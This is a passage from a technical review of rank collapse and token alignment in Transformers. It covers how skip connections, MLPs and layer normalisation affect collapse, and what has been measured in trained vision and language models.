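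Yan, Gui and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the same disagreement in BERT. In *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation*, they reported that no singular value was zero at any layer they plotted, yet the average cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth. They concluded that preventing rank collapse doesn't necessarily prevent token uniformity, and they used the skewness of the singular values, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is, as a sign of token uniformity.

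A high cosine can come from just a few features. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity in Transformers. If u lies along a single feature in the 768-token example, deleting that one of the 768 features lowers the mean cosine from 0.9 to about 0. The problem also occurs in speech. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports a mean cosine of 0.46 between random vectors in the speech model wav2vec2, where a few features are exceptionally large.

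Subtracting the mean doesn't make real vectors vary evenly across directions. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model with 4,096 features, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) finds that the 50 main directions account for 47% of the variance among toxic text samples and 40% among safe ones, so more than half lies outside them. The paper compares these figures with the 1.2% that 50 directions would hold if variance were spread evenly. That baseline is too low unless there are many more samples than features, because random noise also looks uneven in a limited sample. In the 768-token example, the 50 main directions of pure noise hold 22% of the variance, compared with an even share of 6.5%.

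### A few very large tokens

A long token can lower a rank measure without any change in the other tokens. If we remove u from the 768-token example, leaving only noise, and stretch one token to length 100, the mean cosine is about 0 and the relative residual is 0.999, so neither indicates collapse. But the stable rank falls from about 190 to 1.08, and the effective rank from squares falls from about 465 to 2.0. The effective rank from singular values is less sensitive and falls from 618 to about 388.

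Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this must happen. Let M be the squared length of the long token and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value is the greatest length that Xv can have for any unit vector v. Choosing v along the long token gives

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, is the average squared cosine between the long token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Since all the squared singular values add up to M + R, the largest accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total. With M = 10,000 and R = 767, that is at least 93%, even if α is zero. The inverse of this share is an upper bound on the stable rank.

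Trained language models contain such tokens. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, the vector of the beginning-of-text token typically grows to 1,000 or 10,000 times its earlier length within the first few layers. At the same layers, the entropy of the squared singular values drops sharply. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, where αR is small compared with M, the entropy almost equals its theoretical bound. The low entropy there comes from the length of one token, not from similarity among the others. Towards the end of the network the other tokens grow, the lengths even out, and the entropy recovers.

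An intervention in LLaMA3 8B supports a causal link. When the researchers removed the first layer's MLP output from the opening marker only, the marker stayed within twice the length of other tokens, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The text gives these values in bits, but the plots label the entropy as normalised, so converting them into effective ranks would be risky. The intervention also changes what later layers receive, since many attention heads normally put most of their weight on the marker. Calculating the entropy with the marker left out of the matrix would test more directly how much the remaining tokens have compressed.

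Linear classifiers for question answering and sentence classification did best on input from layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where the entropy was lowest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues take this as evidence that compression helps such tasks. It is at least evidence that low entropy doesn't necessarily mean lost information.

A similar pattern appears in Evo, a model trained on DNA. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the longest token vectors grow suddenly at layer 11, and that the singular values become more concentrated at the same layer. The paper recommends taking vectors from layer 10, just before these changes. Unlike the LLaMA3 experiment, this result only shows that the two changes happen at the same layer and doesn't establish the cause.

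Differences in vector length may also help explain why Qwen3-8B needs so few components. If token vectors point in nearly the same direction but some are much longer, they are nearly proportional but far from identical. Their cosines are close to 1, and most of the variance around their mean lies along that direction.

Using two measures together doesn't necessarily show whether rank collapse has occurred. *ShiftRAG* (Ko, Jeong and Kim, 2026) diagnoses rank collapse in the language model Gemma 2 from low effective rank and high "token covariance", which it describes as directional alignment between tokens. A large mean shared by the tokens could produce both results even if the differences between tokens stayed intact.

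The proposed remedy is less vulnerable to long token vectors. During training, it rescales each token to length 1 and penalises the squared cosine of every pair. For n tokens of length 1, the squared cosines of all pairs, counting each token with itself, sum to σ_1⁴ + σ_2⁴ + …, while the squared singular values always sum to n. Lowering the penalty therefore makes the singular values more even. Mean cosine has no such link to rank, because positive and negative values can cancel. For example, two tokens at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0) have a mean cosine of −1/3 over distinct pairs, although every squared cosine is 1 and the rank is 1.

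### What a paper should report

A value such as "effective rank 2.6" means little unless readers know how it was calculated. In the 768-token example, effective rank is 425 when calculated from singular values and 2.6 when calculated from their squares. Readers also need to know the threshold used for exact rank, the norm used for a residual and, if the residual is relative, the denominator.

The point in the layer where the measurement is taken matters because layer normalisation removes most differences in length between token vectors. In the example with one token of length 100, the stable rank is 1.08 before normalisation and about 190 after it. A pre-norm model contains both versions of the token matrix in every block, so "layer 20" does not specify which one was measured.

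Papers should also state whether they subtracted a mean, and whether it was the mean of one sequence or of a whole collection of texts. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) subtracts the mean before calculating any cosine, so its values aren't comparable with those of papers that don't. For token collapse, values from before and after centring are both useful, because the first include what the tokens share and the second describe only how they differ. Centring by itself may have little effect on performance. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested five text-embedding models and found that subtracting the mean without rescaling the vectors changed average benchmark scores by at most 0.15 percentage points.

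Finally, readers need to know which vectors went into the matrix. The opening marker of a text can dominate a rank measure, so researchers should give results with and without it. Averaging the token vectors in each sentence raises the cosine, because their differences partly cancel while the shared mean remains. In the 768-token example, averages of 20 tokens would have a mean cosine of 0.994 instead of 0.9. Holmström and colleagues found a comparable effect in a score for how often vectors from different languages are close neighbours. Subtracting the mean changed the score by at most 0.010 for tokens but by up to 0.127 for sentence averages. They recommend that papers report at least both the mean cosine of random pairs and the number of components.

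## What skip connections, MLPs and layer normalisation change

The theorems showing that the residual goes to zero apply to attention-only networks. A full Transformer block also has skip connections, an MLP and layer normalisation, and researchers disagree about how far each prevents collapse, partly because they measure different things. For example, a skip connection can preserve the size of the differences between tokens while the part they share grows. The residual then stays constant, but the cosine similarities between tokens still go to 1.

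### Paths around the attention layers

Dong and colleagues extend their path decomposition to skip connections by letting a path bypass a layer. With L layers of H heads each, the number of paths that pass through exactly l attention layers is H^l times the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. One path bypasses every layer and carries the input to the output unchanged.

From this they derive that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the final residual is at least as large as the initial one, however deep the network. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so the attention layers output zero and the tokens never change. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but the example network does no useful computation, and the result doesn't cover typical weights. Their upper bound for networks with skip connections is too loose to be useful, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open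 problem.

Dong and colleagues also tested which paths matter in six-layer networks trained to memorise random labels, sort letters, and decide which points lie on a convex hull. After training, they added up the outputs of randomly chosen paths of the same length and scored the result. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They conclude that these networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks. The test doesn't measure whether a path that scores badly alone still improves the full sum.

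### Random weights still align the tokens

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* examines typical weights at the start of training. Noci and colleagues multiply the attention output by α_1 and the MLP output by α_2 before adding each to the skip connection. They assume uniform attention, an MLP without its nonlinear function, no layer normalisation, and independent random weights that preserve a vector's expected squared length. As before, C(X) is the sum of the dot products of all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself. With g = (1 + α_1²)^L, their two lemmas give the expected values after L layers as

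E C(X_L) = (1 + α_2²)^L × g C(X_0)

E ‖X_L‖_F² = (1 + α_2²)^L × ( ‖X_0‖_F² + (g − 1) C(X_0)/n )

Suppose the n input tokens have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so C(X_0) and ‖X_0‖_F² both equal n. Leaving out the common factor, the dot products sum to gn and the squared lengths to n + g − 1. The difference, (n − 1)(g − 1), is the total for the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tokens, so their average dot product is (g − 1)/n. The average squared length is (g + n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other gives

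correlation = (g − 1) / (g + n − 1)

The MLP factor cancels because a random linear map enlarges the shared part and the differences equally. For 128 tokens, the correlation depends on depth as follows:

| Layers | α_1 = 1 | α_1² = 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.330 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.970 | 0.012 |
| 24 | 0.99999 | 0.013 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.013 |

The path decomposition explains the 0.97. With 12 layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, there are 2¹² = 4,096 paths. Uniform attention gives every token the same average, so each of the 4,095 paths that pass through attention adds the same vector to all tokens. These vectors are uncorrelated and each has an expected squared length of 1/128, so their sum has an expected squared length of about 32. The remaining path bypasses every layer and adds the token's original vector, which has squared length 1. The shared part is therefore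 about 32/33 of the total, or 0.97.

Attention adds the same vector to every token here, so the residual doesn't change. Dong's inequality holds with equality for every choice of value matrices, yet the relative residual falls from 0.996 to about 0.17 over 12 layers. The two papers' results are compatible, although Dovonon and colleagues describe them as contradictory, because one concerns the residual itself and the other concerns its size relative to the token matrix.

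Uniform attention is an idealisation, but Noci and colleagues show that it becomes exact at initialisation as the queries and keys get wider. Their simulations with about 512 dimensions match the theory closely. The calculation assumes random weights, so it doesn't establish what happens after training.

### Scaling the branches

Setting α_1² to 1/L prevents the alignment in this model because (1 + 1/L)^L stays below e, about 2.72. Noci and colleagues prove more generally that, for input tokens of equal length, constant nonzero values of α_1 and α_2 make the correlation approach 1 as depth increases. If α_1² and α_2² are both proportional to 1/L, the correlation has a limit below 1 unless the inputs are already perfectly aligned.

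They tested the scaling on German-to-English translation, in a model with six encoder and six decoder layers trained by stochastic gradient descent. The post-norm version scored 31.36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Removing layer normalisation and starting the branch scale at 1/√L raised the score to 32.79. Also changing the scale of the attention scores produced most of the gain, raising BLEU to 35.69, slightly above the 35.39 of the post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser.

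Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, also find that scaling branches by 1/√N in an N-layer model prevents rank collapse. They combine this with starting weights chosen to keep the variance constant, and prove that the correlation then stays below 1 − 1/e², or about 0.86. In their experiments, models with up to 768 layers converged.

Scaling can also reverse alignment that appears during training. Trochelmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer post-norm language model at a learning rate of 0.01. With unscaled branches, the tokens aligned, their variance grew and training diverged. When the branches were scaled down enough, to as little as 1/(2L), both trends reversed before the model failed. Variance could still grow again later in training, so they penalised it. Since both trends reversed together, the experiment doesn't isolate alignment as the cause of the failure.

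In a post-norm block, enlarging the skip connection has the same effect as shrinking the branch, because layer normalisation removes any common factor. LN(aX + cF(X)) therefore depends only on the ratio c/a, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to the variance.

According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), when smaller branches let the skip connections dominate, a network preserves rank but receives less of the gradient signal that encourages its layers to build on one another. The paper also cites a result by Alman and Song (2025) that small weights can make a network with skip connections equivalent to a single attention layer. Zero value matrices, as in Dong's example, are the extreme case.

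*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) adds a second condition for a good initialisation, which is avoiding entropy collapse, where tokens attend to too few others. Its theory, for infinitely long sequences, describes both entropy collapse and rank collapse, and gives choices of skip strength and initial weight scale that avoid both.

*Homogenized Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that deep attention stacks must avoid collapse at initialisation to learn meaningful features. However, it describes rank collapse as a weaker condition in which tokens need only concentrate in a low-dimensional subspace, not become identical.

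### When queries and keys stop learning

As explained earlier, the query and key matrices receive no gradient when attention is uniform and the tokens are identical. The formula that Noci and colleagues use to prove this also covers tokens that are merely similar. It makes the response of a layer's output S to its query matrix proportional to

E ‖∂S/∂W_Q‖_F² ∝ E[ ‖X‖_F² × ‖XᵀX − n m mᵀ‖_F² ]

where m is the mean token. The matrix XᵀX − n m mᵀ equals RᵀR, with R the residual. If the token matrix keeps its size, shrinking the residual by a factor of 10 therefore shrinks the query gradient by a factor of 100.

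For n Gaussian tokens of fixed length with correlation c, the root-mean-square gradient is proportional to 1 − c for queries and to √(1 + (n − 1)c) for values. With 128 tokens, raising c from 0.012 to 0.97 makes the query gradients about 33 times smaller and the value gradients about 7 times larger. Noci and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is one reason Transformers train better with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

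Tokens that are proportional but differ in length have a nonzero covariance, contrary to the paper's aside about rank-one matrices, so the queries still receive a gradient. In a pre-norm block, however, layer normalisation makes tokens that are positive multiples of one another identical before attention is applied, so the gradient vanishes.

Normalisation also matters in the random network above, because it returns the growing tokens to a fixed length, which shrinks the differences between them. Without it, the residual keeps its original size, so the query gradient doesn't vanish as long as attention stays uniform.

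Training might still restore the differences between tokens by adjusting the layers before the collapse. But Noci and colleagues found that in post-norm translation models trained with Adam, escaping the collapsed state became harder as depth increased.

### What trained weights can do

Training can give the value matrices properties that random ones lack. The eigenvalue theorem of Dovonon and colleagues shows how this changes the outcome, for the simplified layer introduced earlier:

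X becomes X + P X W

As before, every layer uses the same attention matrix P and weights W, and each pairing of their eigenvalues p and h has the multiplier 1 + hp. The theorem assumes that P has only positive entries and enough eigenvectors to describe any pattern across the tokens. For a given h, the size of 1 + hp is greatest at one end of the range of p, so only the largest eigenvalue of P, which is 1, or the smallest can dominate. If a single multiplier dominates, then after ℓ layers

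X_ℓ ≈ (1 + hp)^ℓ s a vᵀ

where a is the eigenvector of P, v is that of W, and the number s depends on the input.

If p = 1 dominates, all entries of a are equal and the tokens become identical apart from their common scale. If the smallest eigenvalue dominates, the tokens become proportional, with some pointing in opposite directions. (The paper's summary theorem gives the same eigenvalue for both cases, but its earlier theorem distinguishes them.) The opposite signs follow from the positive weights π, one per token, that satisfy πᵀP = πᵀ. Every eigenvector a with an eigenvalue other than 1 satisfies πᵀa = 0, and since a is nonzero and the weights are positive, a must have both positive and negative entries.

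The mean cosine can fail to reveal this second case, because it is still 0.97 when 127 tokens are on one side of the origin and one is on the other.

Dovonon and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Noci and colleagues partly because Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention. But even under that assumption, whether the tokens align depends on the weights. Uniform attention leaves the residual unchanged and turns the mean token m into m + Wᵀm. If W multiplies every vector by −0.5, the mean token halves in every layer and the relative residual goes to 1. With a new random W in each layer, the expected squared length of the mean token instead doubles per layer, and the tokens align.

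To test the theorem, Dovonon and colleagues trained models with the eigenvalues of W restricted to lie between −1 and 0, or between 0 and 1. In a small Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), the negative range reduced smoothing on all three of their measures and the positive range increased it, as predicted. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the restrictions barely changed the frequency ratio or the cosine similarity and had only some effect on effective rank in later layers.

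Layer normalisation may contribute to this difference. In a pre-norm layer, a negative gain reverses the sign of the vectors that enter attention, which has the same effect as reversing the sign of W. An attention step designed to separate tokens can then bring them together. Dovonon and colleagues saw this reversal in pre-norm layers with random negative gains. In a post-norm layer, the gain acts on the sum of input and output, so a negative gain reverses the sign of the whole token and doesn't change the balance between the part tokens share and their differences.

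The theorem doesn't cover complete Transformers. Normalisation and MLPs break the simple relation between the eigenvalues of the separate matrices and those of the whole layer. Real attention also changes from layer to layer as the tokens change.

### Training without skip connections

Tests that remove skip connections from a trained model leave its other parts with inputs they never learned to handle. Masumura and Taki avoided this mismatch by training networks based on ViT-Tiny without skip connections from the start. Accuracy improved from one layer to two, then fell:

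| Depth | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 48.6% | 17.2% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The results at depth 12 match random guessing on datasets with 10 and 100 classes. The ordinary ViT-Tiny, with skip connections, reached 93.3% and 73.1%.

Masumura and Taki attribute the decline to rank collapse, but skip connections also give gradients a direct route to earlier layers, and their test doesn't separate the two effects. Their modified attention, which mixes each layer's scores with earlier ones, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 85.7% at depth 4, but its accuracy also fell to 10% at depth 12. In the earlier measurements on untrained networks, the same method had a relative residual of 0.397 at depth 12. If the settings were comparable, the network failed to train even though its tokens were distinct at the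 start, which suggests an obstacle other than initial collapse.

### MLPs can enlarge differences

An MLP processes each token separately, so it can't separate identical tokens, but it can push similar ones apart. Dong and colleagues measure this ability by the Lipschitz constant λ: the MLP enlarges any difference, measured in their composite size, by at most a factor of λ. For an attention network with MLPs but no skip connections, their bound becomes

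‖res(X_L)‖_1,∞ ≤ (4βHλ/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) × ‖res(X_0)‖_1,∞^(3^L)

This is the earlier bound with an extra factor of λ, because the MLP can undo part of each attention layer's contraction. The rate is still doubly exponential once the residual is small, because attention then reduces a residual of size r to the order of r³, and multiplying that by a fixed λ can't restore it to r. A larger λ only lowers the initial residual below which the bound guarantees convergence. With λ = 100, this threshold is 10 times smaller. Since this is an upper bound, a large λ allows slower collapse but doesn't guarantee it. Dong and colleagues also warn that a larger λ makes the model more sensitive to small changes in the input and can make it harder to train.

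At initialisation, MLPs may even make tokens more alike in direction. Kedia and colleagues calculate the correlation at the output of an MLP with the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. If r is the correlation at the input and p the share of entries that dropout removes at random during training, the output correlation is

(1 − p) × ( 1/π + r/2 + (1/2 − 1/π) r² )

| Input correlation | Output without dropout | Output with 10% dropout |
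|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.485 | 0.436 |
| 0.65 | 0.720 | 0.648 |
| 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.824 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

By Kedia and colleagues' formula, an MLP without dropout raises every correlation between tokens that is below 1, although they credit both ReLU and dropout with reducing the correlation. ReLU reduces the correlation of the tokens' variations around the mean, but its outputs are never negative, so they also share a positive mean. The MLP's second linear map turns this shared mean into a direction common to all tokens.

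With 10% dropout, the MLP lowers correlations above about 0.65, and Kedia and colleagues find that the correlation in the whole network settles below 1. This happens because dropout adds different random noise to each token. The noise would make even identical tokens differ, but it adds no information that distinguishes their content, and it disappears when dropout is switched off after training.

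A trained MLP may behave differently from a random one. It can have large weights where similar tokens differ in ways that matter, but the random-weight formula doesn't predict how often training produces such weights.

Cirrincione argues that the MLP isn't needed to prevent rank collapse and that its essential role is to create directions outside the span of the original tokens, which attention supposedly can't do. But attention can do this through its value matrix. If every token is a multiple of (1, 0), a value matrix that rotates vectors by 90 degrees makes every attention output a multiple of (0, 1). Cirrincione's own proof about skip connections relies on attention producing such a direction.

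Cirrincione also argues from the fact that a network of attention and skip connections is approximately linear for small changes in its input. The same is true of every smooth function, including an MLP with the GELU nonlinearity, so the argument doesn't identify anything that only an MLP can do.

### The dispute over layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues state that layer normalisation "plays no role" in preventing collapse. For each column of the token matrix, their formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. They absorb the division into the value matrix and conclude that the layer has the same form as before. But layer normalisation rescales each row, since rows are tokens and columns are features. Wu and colleagues point out that row scaling multiplies the token matrix from the left, so the value matrix on the right can't absorb it.

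The conclusion doesn't follow even for the operation Dong and colleagues wrote down. Subtracting the column means removes the mean token and leaves only the residual. Dividing by the column standard deviations then scales the residual so that each feature has variance 1. The relative residual is therefore 1 however similar the tokens were, provided every feature varied at least slightly. The value matrix that absorbs this scaling grows without limit as the tokens converge, so it no longer satisfies the theorem's bound β.

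Wu and colleagues analyse a version of layer normalisation that scales every token to length 1 without subtracting the mean of its features. They prove that attention with this normalisation and no skip connections can still make all tokens identical. The theorem assumes bounded query and key matrices, orthogonal value matrices, a mask through which every token can reach every other, and at most as many tokens as features, with an input of full rank. Then

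μ(X_t) ≤ C (1 − n ε^(2ρ))^(t/(2ρ))

where μ is the Frobenius norm of the residual after t layers, ρ is the radius of the mask, ε is a positive number with nε < 1, and C is a constant.

Because the input has full rank, some vector has a dot product of 1 with every token, so all tokens lie on the same side of a plane. Attention averages the tokens, which keeps them on that side and draws their directions together. An orthogonal value matrix rotates or reflects all tokens in the same way, which preserves the angles between them, and normalisation changes only their lengths. A similar result holds with a causal mask, which stops later tokens from influencing earlier ones, if no pair of input tokens has a negative cosine.

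Other value matrices can prevent collapse, as Wu and colleagues show with two tokens. The first attends only to itself, and the second gives each token a weight of 1/2. The value matrix has rows (1, w) and (0, 1), with w greater than 1, so it turns a token (x, y) into (x, wx + y). For w = 2, let the first token be (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged, and let the second start at (−1, 0):

| Layers | Second token, no normalisation | Second token, with normalisation |
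|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.707, −0.707) |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | (−0.533, −0.846) |
| 3 | (−0.125, 0.125) | (−0.505, −0.863) |
| 4 | (−0.063, 0.438) | (−0.501, −0.866) |
| Limit | (0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.866) |

Without normalisation, averaging halves the second token's first feature in every layer. Through the value matrix, this feature pushes the second token away from the first, so the push fades as the feature shrinks, and the tokens become identical. Normalisation restores the second token's length, which keeps the push strong enough to balance the pull from averaging. In the limit, the normalised tokens have a cosine of −0.866 and form a matrix of rank 2.

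More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, attention with layer normalisation and a causal mask has at least 2^k equilibria of rank k, for every k from one to full rank. For a set of inputs with positive measure, the tokens don't approach a rank-one matrix. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce this behaviour, and in simulations only small sets of starting points led to these equilibria.

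Their BERT experiments are more encouraging. In randomly initialised attention-only versions, adding layer normalisation kept the residual from falling to zero, whereas skip connections alone made it unstable in deep layers. However, the plots don't divide the residual by the total size of the matrix. Standard normalisation gives a matrix of 128 tokens with 768 features a total size of about 314 at initialisation, so a residual well above zero can still be a small part of it.

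### Before or after the skip connection

The position of the normalisation affects how quickly tokens align. In the random network with uniform attention, a post-norm layer divides the part the tokens share and the differences between them by nearly the same factor, so the ratio of the two grows as it would without normalisation. The correlation of the 128 tokens again reaches about 0.97 after 12 layers.

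A pre-norm layer normalises only the input to the attention step, so the vector that attention adds has a limited length while the tokens grow. If the layers are wide and the input tokens start at the normalised length, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.79 after 12 layers. The squared length of the shared part eventually grows by a nearly constant amount per layer instead of doubling. This agrees with simulations by Noci and colleagues, in which pre-norm slowed the alignment of tokens in networks with unscaled branches. With branches scaled by 1/√L, the placement of normalisation made little difference.

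*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) finds the same contrast in a model that treats depth as continuous time t. Under post-norm, the variance of the token directions shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays exponentially and each further halving takes a fixed number of layers. Under pre-norm, the rate is proportional to the variance divided by t, so the variance decays as a power of 1/t and each further halving takes a number of layers proportional to the current depth. The paper concludes that pre-norm makes better use of deep layers. Slower alignment only partly supports this conclusion, because adding a vector of limited length also changes a large token less.

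### Exact rank and almost every input

Cirrincione claims that, for fixed attention weights, adding the attention output to the input through a skip connection increases the rank of almost every token matrix below full rank. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, or no volume, in the space of all n-by-d matrices. The whole set of matrices below full rank also has measure zero in that space, so the claim would hold even if the skip connection never increased the rank. A useful theorem would have to measure the exceptions within the set of matrices of a given rank.

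A direct calculation shows what such a theorem could say for rank one. Let the tokens be proportional, X = avᵀ, and consider one attention head with matrix P and combined value and output matrix W. The layer returns

avᵀ + (Pa)(Wᵀv)ᵀ

This has rank 2 if Pa isn't a multiple of a and Wᵀv isn't a multiple of v. Typical proportional tokens with different lengths meet both conditions. Identical tokens fail the first, because a is then a column of ones and Pa = a. Every token becomes v + Wᵀv, so the tokens stay identical whatever the weights. They also stay identical with several heads, since each head adds the same vector to every token.

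The proof's example has one nonzero token and zeros elsewhere, so the tokens are proportional but very unequal in length. It therefore doesn't cover identical tokens, the state that attention-only networks approach.

An increase in exact rank would not show that tokens had moved away from collapse. In the random network with uniform attention and no MLPs, the residual of the 128 orthogonal tokens always has rank 127, so the token matrix always has rank at least 127, but the correlation between tokens still goes to 1. In Wu's two-token example, the matrix has rank 2 at every finite layer with or without normalisation, but the tokens converge to identical tokens only without it.

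## What has been measured in trained vision and language models

In the random network with unscaled skip connections, 128 unrelated tokens reached a correlation of about 0.97 after 12 layers. Training changes the weights, so a trained model may behave differently. Researchers have measured tokens in many trained models with all their components in place. They usually find that tokens become more aligned with depth, though in at least one model they become less aligned. In these studies, no working model had identical tokens.

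### Similar attention maps and similar tokens

Dovonon and colleagues trace the first observation in Transformers to DeepViT, a 2021 study of image models by Zhou and colleagues. DeepViT reported that self-attention layers grew more similar to one another with depth, as measured by their attention maps (the matrices P of attention weights) rather than their tokens.

Attention maps can be similar across layers even when the tokens differ. For example, if every token attends only to itself in every layer, all the maps are the same, whatever the tokens are. Identical tokens, however, always lead to identical maps, because their scores are equal and so, without a mask, every head in every later layer gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n. Maps should therefore become more similar as a network collapses, but they should also do so when attention settles into a fixed pattern without collapse.

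Two other 2021 papers, by Gong and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, reported rising similarity between the tokens themselves. Dovonon and colleagues class both results as evidence about the angles between tokens, and so about alignment. In 2022, Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued that an image model inevitably loses high-frequency components as it gets deeper, even with skip connections and multiple attention heads. If so, the relative residual would shrink.

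### Image models that align their tokens, and one that separates them

Dovonon and colleagues calculated the high-to-low frequency ratio, mean cosine similarity and effective rank at each layer of several pretrained models. Four were ImageNet models: ViT-B and DeiT-B, with 12 layers, and ViT-L and DeiT3-L, with 24. (The DeiT models share the Vision Transformer's design but were trained differently.) In all four, the measures approached their collapsed values with depth. Effective rank was the least consistent, as it didn't fall steadily and stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models, but dropped further in the 24-layer ones. Although the tokens became aligned and the relative residual shrank, the 12-layer models were still far from rank one.

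A ViT-Tiny trained on CIFAR-100 did the opposite on all three measures. Crammed BERT, a language model designed to be trained on a single graphics processor in one day, alternated between more and less smoothing.

The paper also reports how much each type of step changes the measures:

| Model | Cosine: normalisation | Cosine: attention | Cosine: MLP | Effective rank: normalisation | Effective rank: attention | Effective rank: MLP |
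|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −0.061 | +0.163 | +0.005 | +10.4 | −10.2 | −10.3 |
| DeiT-B | −0.064 | +0.192 | −0.052 | +12.4 | −14.3 | −8.8 |
| ViT-L | +0.002 | +0.072 | −0.058 | +17.7 | −18.7 | −17.3 |
| DeiT3-L | −0.166 | +0.211 | +0.117 | +19.2 | −16.9 | −21.1 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | +0.006 | +0.040 | −0.078 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +5.2 |
| Crammed BERT | −0.274 | +0.263 | +0.111 | +6.1 | −5.9 | −6.5 |

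Attention raises the cosine similarity in every model, including the one that separates its tokens. In that model, the MLP lowers the similarity by almost twice as much as attention raises it. Attention also lowers the frequency ratio there by 0.165, while the MLP raises it by 0.425. A trained MLP can therefore more than offset attention, a possibility that theory left open, but in the ImageNet models it doesn't do so consistently.

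The effective-rank columns show similar losses for attention and MLPs, but in the ImageNet models and Crammed BERT these losses roughly cancel the gains from the block's two normalisations. The net change per block is 2 × 10.4 − 10.2 − 10.3, or about 0.3, for ViT-B, and between −0.5 and 1.7 for the others. The likely reason is that normalisation raises the effective rank by making token lengths more equal, and the skip connection then restores the unequal lengths. If so, most of the apparent loss in the attention and MLP columns comes from undoing the normalisation. Some of the cosine changes may have the same cause, mainly in DeiT3-L and Crammed BERT, where normalisation lowers the cosine most.

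Depth can't explain why ViT-Tiny differs from ViT-B, since both normally have 12 layers. The two models differ in width, image size, data and training. Whether a ViT-B oversmooths also depends on its particular weights. Dovonon and colleagues found that ViT-B's tokens grew similar, but Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with the DeiT-3 recipe and found that the mean cosine stayed low at the output of every layer.

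### Peaks near 1 in GPT-2 and ViT-B

In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles, and ViT-B on CIFAR-100. They plotted the distribution of cosines between tokens at several layers, including layers 12 and 24 of GPT-2. In both models the distribution peaked sharply at 1.0 at every layer plotted, which is the partial rank collapse described earlier.

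Such a peak doesn't show that any cosine is exactly 1. A value written as 1.0 could be anything from 0.95 upwards, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A violin plot also smooths the distribution, so it cannot separate cosines of exactly 1 from cosines slightly below it. Two token vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9999 still differ by 1.4% of that length, and later layers can enlarge such small differences.

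The plots show groups of closely aligned tokens in two trained models with skip connections, MLPs and normalisation. They don't give the fraction of pairs in the peak. Even cosines of exactly 1 would show only that the tokens are proportional. Testing whether the tokens are proportional or identical would require the token lengths and how far the cosines fall short of 1, preferably on a logarithmic scale.

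### BERT: aligned tokens in a full-rank matrix

Researchers had reported similar tokens in language models by 2022. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* linked the effect to the parameters of layer normalisation. Dovonon and colleagues read its analysis as implying that oversmoothing wouldn't occur without normalisation.

The study of token uniformity by Yan and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that tokens in a trained model can become more aligned without losing rank. In BERT, they found that cosine similarity rose but no singular value was zero. When they compared the input with layers 7 and 12 on a dataset of paraphrases, the median normalised singular value fell from 0.12 to 0.0397. The token vectors therefore pointed in similar directions without being multiples of one another.

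On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the singular values became more skewed with depth, but less so in the last layer. Yan and colleagues attribute this exception to training on the task's labels, which affects that layer most directly.

They explain the full rank partly by position vectors, which they say the model adds to each layer's output. But BERT adds them only once, before the first layer. Skip connections explain the full rank better, because they carry the differences between input tokens forward.

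Yan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goyal and colleagues (2020), in which a classifier that used one token's vector performed almost as well when it used another token's vector instead. The vectors must therefore share the information the classifier uses, but they can still differ in other respects. For example, each token's vector in a film review might encode both the token's own word and the fact that the review is positive.

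### Current language models

In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) measured the mean cosine similarity in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. They used 50 sequences at a time from web text, Wikipedia or computer code, and measured each layer before attention and again after the skip connection had added the attention output. The mean was positive at every layer of every model, but this is weak evidence of alignment because a mean of 0.05 would also be positive.

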